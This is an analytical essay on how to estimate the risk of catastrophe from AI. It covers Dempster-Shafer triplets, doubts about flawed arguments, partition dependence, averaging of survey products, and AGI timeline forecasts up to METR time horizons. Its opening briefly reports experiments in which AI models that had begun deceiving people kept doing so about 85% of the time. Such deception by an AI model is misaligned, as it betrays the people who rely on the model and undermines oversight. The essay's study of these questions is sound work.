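*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief published in May by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes measuring ignorance about AI risk separately from probability, using a theory developed by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Lohn argues that probability works well for randomness but badly for ignorance, and that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance. In one set of experiments, AI models that had begun to deceive people kept it up about 85% of the time. That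 figure is a frequency, but experts still don't know when a model would begin to deceive or how society would respond.

Lohn explains the theory with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. You might ask three questions about the next roll:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? Only one face certainly has one, so the Belief is 1/6.
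- How much is left after subtracting the evidence against a star? Two faces are certainly blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6.
- How likely is a star? One of the three visible faces has a star, so a reasonable probability is 1/3.

The last answer assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. If each hidden face has a 50% chance of a star, the probability of rolling one is 5/12, or 42%. If you apply Laplace's rule to the visible faces, each hidden face has a 2/5 chance of a star, and the probability of rolling one is 37%. Belief and Plausibility stay at 1/6 and 4/6 because they don't depend on any guess about the hidden faces.

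For AI, Lohn suggests recording three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The die's triplet would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in catastrophe is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Elga's range of 10% to 80% would be [0.1, 0.2, 0.7]. For one person and one claim, the triplet contains the same information as a range. But Lohn warns that we can't always treat Belief and Plausibility as limits on a probability, especially after combining conflicting sources.

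He applies the triplets to a study in which a group concerned about AI gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.25 and a sceptical group gave it 0.001. To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn divides the certainty of catastrophe, C, by C plus the certainty of no catastrophe, N. These two triplets then fit the groups' answers:

| Group | Triplet | C/(C + N) | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
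| Sceptical | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 |

In these figures, the two groups' probabilities differ 250-fold but their Beliefs are the same, so they agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the groups for triplets. Their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs actually differed. The concerned group was impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics were impressed by how slowly sweeping changes usually happen.

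### Combining two experts

The theory also has rules for combining evidence. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If they have no ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's confidence in catastrophe is paired with the other's confidence in no catastrophe.

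Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Lohn also tries treating the rest of each expert's confidence as ignorance, and treating each expert as only 30% reliable.

| What the experts' figures mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
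| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| No ignorance, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| No ignorance, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

So the same two statements, "15%" and "20%", can produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst prefers. Asking the experts what they meant would remove much of this spread, which is a good argument for Lohn's extra questions, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule.

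Dempster's rule gives 0.042, which may also look odd because it is lower than either expert's figure. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes's theorem for two independent pieces of evidence and a starting probability of 50%. Both experts' figures are below 50%, so they count as evidence against catastrophe. But if everyone had started at 1%, the same figures would be strong evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes's theorem would combine them to give 81%. The rule therefore depends on a starting probability that few people would choose for human extinction.

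It also depends on the experts being independent, which people who estimate AI risk often aren't. For experts who have studied the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. It turns the two triplets for 30% reliability into [0.052, 0.248, 0.7].

Lohn admits that combination rules can give paradoxical results. In an invented example, one expert gives 99% to a safe future and 1% to extinction, and another gives 99% to a permanent dictatorship and 1% to extinction. Dempster's rule makes extinction certain because it is the only outcome both experts consider possible. Yager's rule gives extinction a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance. Yager's rule is safer, but it represents two very confident experts who disagree as if they knew almost nothing.

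### What the triplets leave unsettled

A more basic problem is that Lohn's formula for turning triplets into probabilities can make catastrophe certain even when an expert is almost completely ignorant. An expert with some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance might have the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8], which the formula turns into 0.2/(0.2 + 0), or a probability of 1. The triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] gives the same result. For someone completely ignorant, the formula gives 0/0, which has no value.

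The formula assumes that what we don't know would divide in the same proportions as what we do know. This is reasonable for a die whose hidden faces probably resemble the visible ones, but not for a new technology. An alternative is to split the ignorance equally, so that [0.2, 0, 0.8] gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Lohn seems to have this in mind when he says in a footnote that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, but his formula doesn't do this.

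With an equal split, the triplets for the sceptical and concerned groups give probabilities of about 25% and 50%, and the 250-fold gap shrinks to a factor of two. His main point still holds with other numbers. The triplets [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] have the same Belief but give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25 when the ignorance is split equally. However, the sceptics can no longer be half ignorant. Under this method, anyone who puts the risk at 0.001 can assign at most 0.002 to ignorance, and so must claim to know almost everything relevant.

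Ngo's three shares also form a triplet, [0.45, 0.05, 0.5], for the pessimist who started at 90% and set aside half of her credence. Lohn's formula turns this back into 90%, which removes the allowance she made. Splitting the 0.5 equally between the two outcomes gives 70%. The triplet is therefore more informative than either probability, but a government would still have to choose which one to use.

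Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that encourage governments to act. Governments should be careful with such numbers. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7% and the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 99.9%. Both are high because there is so little evidence, and an official who hears only the first could easily mistake it for a very high risk of catastrophe.

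The hardest problem, Lohn acknowledges, is that experts will find Belief and Plausibility as difficult to estimate as probabilities. He calls all of them attempts to quantify the unknowable and tells policymakers to be equally sceptical of each. The new figures might be less accurate because analysts have more practice with probabilities, or more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right. Lohn mainly wants clearer communication. Besides the usual question about probability, he wants policymakers to ask only how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts can give useful answers to both questions in words, but they would have to make up precise numbers.

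## Whether ignorance raises or lowers the estimate

Lohn's triplets leave part of a person's credence unassigned, and anyone who wants a single probability has to divide that part between catastrophe and safety. The possibility that an estimate is mistaken doesn't by itself show whether the risk is higher or lower, though people often draw one of these conclusions from it and can turn out to be right. Worried readers conclude that the risk is higher when experts call a catastrophe almost impossible, and sceptical readers conclude that it is lower when someone forecasts doom from a long chain of guesses.

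### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The scientists can only have calculated this by assuming that their argument is sound, but a reader has to allow for the possibility that it isn't.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with A true or with A false, but not both, so

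P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the upright line means "given". P(X|A) is the figure in the report. P(X|not A) is the fallback estimate, the probability one would give to the catastrophe if the argument proved unsound.

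In their example, the argument looks solid and has only a 0.1% chance of being flawed. The fallback estimate is also 0.1%. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. (Chappell relies on the same reasoning when he warns that an argument for low stakes may contain a mistake.)

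A 0.1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which found that journals had retracted only about 0.006% of them. But the study's statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct rather than error, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1–2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

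Most errors of this last kind wouldn't overturn a paper's conclusion, and physicists checking a collider may be more careful than the average author, so these rates give only a rough idea of how often a safety argument fails. But they are enough to show that nobody should take "one in a billion" at face value, because the chance of a serious mistake would have to be extraordinarily small not to matter.

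The mistake can also be in the theory or the model, where rechecking the arithmetic will not catch it. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

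### The collider cases

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. A key analysis in the collider's safety report put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

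Physicists had argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and the Earth and Moon have survived them. This reasoning was flawed because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, even if most planets had not. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and calculated a new upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year, about 2,000 times lower than the old one.

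This case supports the claim that experts miss serious flaws. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a correct conclusion, which matters for the fallback estimate. "Not A" covers every way a long argument might fail, and many of those failures would leave the catastrophe as unlikely as before.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a dangerous black hole. Physicists gave three arguments that it wouldn't. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, and known physics suggests it couldn't. Even if both arguments failed, cosmic rays should already have created similar black holes inside dense stars. Any that could quickly consume the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see the stars.

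Ord and colleagues praised this approach because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, but they thought it was not enough. Suppose that 1,000 expected deaths is the most anyone would accept for the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the combined argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the fallback estimate would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be "overly bold" to set the estimate that low without a further argument.

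Raising the estimate would also require an argument. Their calculation shows how much depended on the fallback estimate, which the safety report didn't discuss. It doesn't show that the collider was too dangerous to run, since, as they concede, few people would claim to know what the fallback estimate should be.

The original estimates for the colliders were tiny, so following Bostrom's advice to allow for such flaws would almost certainly raise them. The same advice would not necessarily raise estimates of other risks.

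### What decides the direction

Subtracting the original estimate from both sides of the formula makes this clear:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)]

The left side is the change that doubt makes to the estimate. It is positive when the fallback estimate is above the original and negative when it is below. More doubt makes the change larger but never reverses it. Here are some invented examples.

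| Original estimate | Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 50% | 40% | 2% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 68% |

Ord and colleagues say that doubt raises the estimate in their examples only because almost any fallback estimate is higher than one in a billion, and that doubt would likewise lower an extremely high estimate. People who quote the paper as proof that uncertainty makes existential risk worse leave this out.

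The last three rows of the table describe readers who distrust the same forecast to the same degree, yet one ends up at 21% and another at 68%. They could agree completely about the quality of the forecaster's argument and still disagree about the risk. Without a fallback estimate, they could say only that the probability is between 20% and 80%, which Lohn would write as the triplet [0.2, 0.2, 0.6].

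A forecaster can overlook the fallback estimate, which is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Carlsmith's product covers only catastrophes that fit all six of his premises, and he called it a lower bound. Sceptics often make the same omission when they reject an argument for doom and treat the risk as zero. This sets the fallback estimate at 0%, which would need its own good argument.

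A fallback estimate can come from another argument, such as the observation that no technology has yet ended humanity. That argument might be flawed too, so it needs its own fallback, and so on, but each further fallback has less effect on the final estimate. Suppose the reader who gives the original forecast a 40% chance of being sound has a second argument that puts the risk at 2%, and that this argument has a 70% chance of being sound if the first fails. Only 18% of her credence (0.6 × 0.3) now depends on a further fallback estimate. Whatever that estimate is, her final probability must lie between 21% and 39%, compared with 20% to 80% without the second argument.

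But this works only if the second argument stays fairly trustworthy when the first fails. Someone who thinks superhuman AI has no useful precedent will not trust the record of past technologies either, so they still have no basis for assigning most of their credence.

Another objection is that the formula proves too much. Nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so perhaps nobody should drop one. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This answer is sensible, but it relies on knowing that pencils have no plausible way of causing a catastrophe. The fallback estimate for AI likewise has to come from what people know about AI.

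### Why counting possibilities doesn't help

Someone who knows nothing could fall back on the principle of indifference to get an estimate, but she would first have to decide what the possibilities are. Alexander's 50% rule had the same problem.

*AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways for humanity to survive AI. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, Grossi (2025) explains that the three philosophers treat these as four layers of protection. Each layer matters only if the earlier ones have failed, and doom follows if all four fail. A person could be indifferent about this list in at least three ways. She could give doom and survival 50% each. She could give each of the five outcomes in the table below an equal share. Or she could give each layer a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed.

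| Outcome | Equal shares | 50% for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | 20% | 50% |
| Humanity bans the research that would make it so | 20% | 25% |
| Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity (alignment) | 20% | 12.5% |
| People reliably detect and disable the AI systems that would destroy humanity (oversight) | 20% | 6.25% |
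| All four fail, and AI destroys humanity | 20% | 6.25% |

The same ignorance about AI therefore gives a risk of 50%, 20% or 6.25%, depending only on how a person divides up the possibilities. Philosophers and psychologists call this partition dependence.

The list may also be incomplete. Grossi adds a fifth layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of and gives it a 50% chance of working, which cuts the risk from 6.25% to 3.125%. If this layer is really four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. He doubts that anyone can tell how many such stories there are, because people are bad at foreseeing what a technology will do. Engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones.

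Grossi concludes that nobody can give the risk of doom a number or even a range, only a probability that depends on what the unknown stories are. Yet his own calculation gives a range of zero to 6.25%, because extra layers of protection can only lower the risk. That range is no more reliable than the 50% he gives to each layer, and it allows only for unknown ways to survive. There might equally be unknown ways to die. Suppose there are four other dangers, each with an independent 50% chance of destroying humanity (again, invented figures). The chance of surviving all four would be 6.25%, and the chance of surviving the known danger would be 93.75%, so the risk of doom would be about 94%. Imagining four more unknown safeguards instead would bring the risk close to zero.

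### A revision that doesn't add up

Grossi also argues that the risk is higher than 6.25% even for someone who is indifferent about every layer. His reason is that people will probably use AI to oversee AI. He therefore divides oversight into two kinds, O1, which depends on aligned AI, and O2, which doesn't. If alignment has failed, O1 can't work. He splits the 50% for oversight equally between the two kinds, which leaves O2 with 25%. Oversight then fails 75% of the time, and the risk is

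0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. He gets 10.4% when he divides oversight into three kinds instead of two, so his answer also depends on the partition.

A more serious problem is that Grossi's probabilities contradict each other. He says that if AI is aligned, O1 is certain to work. Alignment has a 50% chance, assuming the first two layers have failed, so O1 must have a 50% chance as well. But he gives O1 only 25% when he splits oversight equally.

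There are several ways to make the figures consistent, and they lead to very different results:

- If oversight as a whole keeps its 50%, O1 uses up all of it. Oversight then never works when alignment fails, and the risk is 12.5%.
- If O1 and O2 have 50% each and can't both work, O2 must work whenever alignment fails, and the risk is zero.
- If O2 has a 50% chance whether or not AI is aligned, the risk is 6.25%, as it was at the start.

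A person could still arrive at 9.375% by judging that oversight without aligned AI works only a quarter of the time. That judgement may well be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from indifference.

Grossi's arithmetic is weaker than the idea behind it, which is that safeguards that look separate on a list can fail together. In another of his examples, humanity tries to ban powerful AI and research funding dries up, but someone builds it anyway. The methods of oversight would then be out of date just when people needed them. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors. A calculation that gives each safeguard a fixed probability can easily miss these connections, which can change the result more than the individual probabilities do.

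### Uncertainty and the silent galaxy

Another argument is that uncertainty lowers the estimated risk even without a fallback estimate, because catastrophe requires many uncertain steps. Its method comes from work on extraterrestrial life. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any sign of aliens when the galaxy has so many stars. Scientists often approach his question with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, including how many planets develop life and how long civilisations last.

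In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor in an estimate of how many civilisations exist. They illustrate this with an imaginary equation in which the probability of a civilisation arising at any given star is the product of nine factors. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10^43. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases, because a few low draws are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

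They then applied the method to the real Drake equation, using their own assessment of the scientific uncertainty. The largest uncertainty by far is how often life begins, which could vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. They found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, even before accounting for the failure to detect any aliens.

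Some people think the silence, our failure to detect any other civilisation, shows that civilisations usually destroy themselves, which would be bad news for humanity. Sandberg and colleagues reply that the silence should mostly change our estimates of the factors we know least about. In their calculations, it cuts the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but cuts the median lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of two at most. Anyone who is very unsure how life begins therefore has much less reason to infer from the silence that humanity is doomed, because life may rarely begin at all. In this case, ignorance lowers the estimate of extinction risk. The result would change if scientists could narrow the uncertainty about the early factors, such as how often life begins, to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

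### "Dissolving" the risk from AI

Bates (2022) applied the same method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities with an interest in AI risk, and asked them about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises.

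| Step, given the earlier ones and assuming that someone invents human-level AI | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately orders an AI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% |
| AI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
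| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

The third step is there because the essay covers only out-of-control AI, not AI that people misuse. When asked directly for the probability of the whole catastrophe, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%, which is not far from the product.

Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, and multiply the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, more than half of the products were below 3%, and the essay's headline estimate was 1.6%. The essay's explanation is that a single low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it, since no step can be more than 100% likely.

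This correctly describes what happens to a typical product. But the 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each of the 5,000 products to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same products was just under 10%, so the fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 60 comes entirely from the choice of average.

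The comparison with aliens doesn't justify that choice. In the imaginary galaxy, each set of factors gives some probability that the galaxy is empty, and the 21% is the ordinary mean of those probabilities. Uncertainty has such a large effect because this probability isn't proportional to the expected number of civilisations. An empty galaxy is hardly less likely if we expect a million civilisations than if we expect 100, but it is nearly certain if we expect almost none. With AI, the probability of catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of the six steps. If these vary independently, the mean of the product equals the product of their means, so more uncertainty around each mean doesn't change the answer.

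### Means, medians and steps that move together

A simple example separates the choice of average from the question of whether the steps are connected. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and a person thinks the two values are equally likely. If the values vary independently across steps, there are 64 equally likely combinations.

| Number of steps at 90% | Combinations (out of 64) | Probability of catastrophe | Contribution to the mean |
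|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 0.83 points |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9% | 0.55 points |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% | 0.15 points |
| 3 | 20 | 0.07% | 0.02 points |
| 2 or fewer | 22 | below 0.01% | 0.002 points |

The median is 0.07% and the mean is 1.6%. The mean matches the essay's headline figure only by coincidence, since that figure is a different kind of average. The risk is below 1% in 57 of the 64 combinations, so someone could truthfully say we probably live in a low-risk world. But more than half of the mean comes from the single combination in which everything goes wrong.

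Now suppose that the steps move together, so that all six are at 10% or all six are at 90%. Each step is as uncertain as before, but the mean is now 27%, halfway between 0.0001% and 53%. If there were always exactly three steps at 90% and the other three at 10%, the mean would be 0.07%. So a person can give the same answer about each step and still get an overall probability anywhere from 0.07% to 27%, depending on how the steps are connected.

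Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so his method already accounts for this if people really make that assumption. In the example where the steps are correlated, the first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, credence in the dangerous world should rise from 50% to 90%. The second step then has a probability of 82%, the third 89%, and the rest about 90%. Multiplying all six probabilities gives 27%. Someone who forgets to update, and says 50% every time, gets 1.6%.

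Bates's method deliberately breaks this connection. If one respondent is a pessimist and another an optimist, the computer may combine the pessimist's answer for the first step with the optimist's answer for the second. But if the first step has happened, the pessimist was probably closer to the truth, so the pessimist's answer should count for more on the second. The essay acknowledges that the method is unreliable when the steps are correlated. In this survey, multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives a mean of about 17%, compared with just under 10% when answers are mixed across respondents.

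Correlation was a smaller problem in the work on aliens. Sandberg and colleagues also treat their factors as independent, but acknowledge that Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel have shown that strong enough correlations could matter. They tested two possible sources of correlation, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest effects. One factor, the origin of life, is so uncertain that it produces most of their result. No single step in the AI survey has that much influence, so correlations between the steps matter more.

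### Which average a decision needs

Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between an urn in which 0.1% of the balls are red and one in which 50% are, then draws a ball from it. The chance that it is red is 25%, the ordinary mean of the two percentages, even though she draws only once. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 3%, and anyone who accepted bets on red at that price would expect to lose money. The formula for flawed arguments is also an ordinary mean, of the original estimate and the fallback estimate.

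The geometric mean can be reasonable when the 0.1% and the 50% are two people's opinions about the same evidence. Neither the coin toss nor the axioms of probability requires the ordinary mean in that case, and some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as Lohn's logarithmic pooling. The objection to the 1.6% is that the essay applies this average to products of mixed answers, most of which don't represent anyone's opinion, and then describes the result as the chance of living in one kind of world or another.

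For a one-off decision, then, the relevant figure is the mean, calculated with the connections between the steps included. Suppose that, in the example with six independent steps, the catastrophe would cost 1 million units and complete protection costs 5,000. (All of these figures are invented.) With the mean of 1.6%, the expected loss without protection is about 15,600, so the protection is well worth buying. A government that used the median of 0.07% would put the expected loss at only about 730 and wrongly refuse to pay.

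Bates is right, though, that the spread of possible risks can matter as much as the average. If research could reveal which steps are at 90% before the government has to decide, the government would buy protection only in the 22 combinations where at least four steps are at 90%. Its average cost, including the small risks it accepted, would fall from 5,000 to about 2,000, so the research would be worth up to 3,000. The essay recommends this kind of research, especially into whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. For some steps, research may not give an answer in time. Nobody can fully test whether people could contain an extremely powerful AI until such a system exists, and by then the government may already need the protection.

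## How far the evidence supports dates for transformative AI

The date when AI becomes that powerful determines how long a government has to prepare. It also affects estimates of the risk, because Ord and Carlsmith both start with the chance that such AI becomes possible within the period they consider. Other forecasters ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several definitions.

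### Forecasting from almost nothing

Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Carlsmith's report, also published an attempt to date AGI from very little information, Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College, and who has since learned only how much work went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later year.

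The simplest version treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, used earlier for the bent coin, then gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year after *n* years of failure. From 1956 to 2026 there were 70 failures, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 72. The chance of failing in every one of the 24 years to 2050 is

71/72 × 72/73 × ... × 94/95 = 71/95

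or 75%, because everything else cancels. That leaves a 25% chance of AGI by 2050.

Davidson thinks this is far too high. Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first trial, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely go so fast. He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-year chance, *f*. If this starting assumption carries the weight of one imaginary success, as he prefers, the chance of AGI within *k* more years after *n* failures is

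*k* / (*n* + 1/*f* + *k* − 1)

| First-year chance in 1956 (*f*) | Chance for the next year, after 70 failures | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 2% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should greatly lower the estimate of someone who started out thinking the chance of success each year was high. It should barely change the estimate of someone who started at 1 in 1,000 a year, because they expected to fail for that long anyway. The failure so far is therefore weaker evidence against AGI than many people suppose. Davidson pointed out in 2021 that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must be relying mainly on a belief that was already available in 1956, that building it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

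The record helps only a little in choosing between the rows. Suppose someone in 1956 gave each row a credence of 25% (invented weights). The rows gave probabilities of 1.4%, 59%, 81% and 93% to 70 straight failures. By Bayes's theorem, her credence in Laplace's row should now be 0.6%, and her credences in the other three should be 25%, 35% and 40%. She can almost rule out the first row, but she is nearly as unsure about the others as before. Weighted by these credences, the rows' average probability for 2050 is about 6%.

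The value of *f* therefore has to come from somewhere else. Davidson took it from reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field was openly trying to develop. The eleven he listed had a median completion time of 75 years. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but called all of his arguments for it fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. The estimates also depend on how a trial is defined. If progress depends on computing power instead of calendar time, a decade of rapid growth in computing power contains many more trials. That change alone raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%. After combining several versions and giving 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built, he arrived at 8% by 2036 (with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100.

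Someone who can't justify any single *f* could use a range, as Walley's imprecise beta model does. A prior strength of 2 means that the starting assumption counts for as much as two imaginary years of research. The most optimistic member of the committee treats both years as successes, and the most pessimistic treats both as failures. After 70 real failures, the optimist's chance of failing in every year to 2050 is

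70/72 × 71/73 × ... × 93/95 = (70 × 71)/(94 × 95)

or 56%, so the upper probability of AGI is 44%. The pessimist has never recorded a success, real or imaginary, and stays at zero. The answer is therefore 0 to 44%, or 0 to 26% with a prior strength of 1. The lower end will stay at zero until somebody builds AGI (a case of belief inertia), when nobody will need the forecast any more.

All these figures are for the same event and the same 70 years, and nearly all the variation between them comes from the prior. Near-ignorance about when AGI will arrive rules out confidence that it is close, but gives little support for putting the chance by 2050 at one in a million.

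### From computing power to task length

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high because the best systems fell so far short of AGI, but that reason has since weakened.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already tried to include some of this evidence with a method called biological anchors. She used comparisons with biology, mainly the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and then projected when someone could afford that much. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reports that she had recently moved her median date from 2050 to 2040. The projected date is sensitive to the estimate of how much computation is needed. If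 affordable computing power grew tenfold every five years (a hypothetical rate), a 1,000-fold error in that estimate would move the date by fifteen years. The method also measures what goes into an AI system rather than what the system can do.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures the second directly. It hires skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for humans, and finds the task length at which the rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. It describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes, which is usually much less time than a person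 needs.

These horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend begins. When METR (2026) re-estimated its figures in January with a larger set of tasks, it found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

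In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 16 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. That would take about 300 days if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or about 660 days if it doubles every 196. AI would then be able to complete a month-long programming task half the time in March 2027 or March 2028.

### Why the measurement runs out at 16 hours

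When METR added Mythos to its chart, it also put up a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes to find the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the faster rate, the time horizon would reach a working month in 450 days if it started from 5 hours, and in 119 days if it started from 66.

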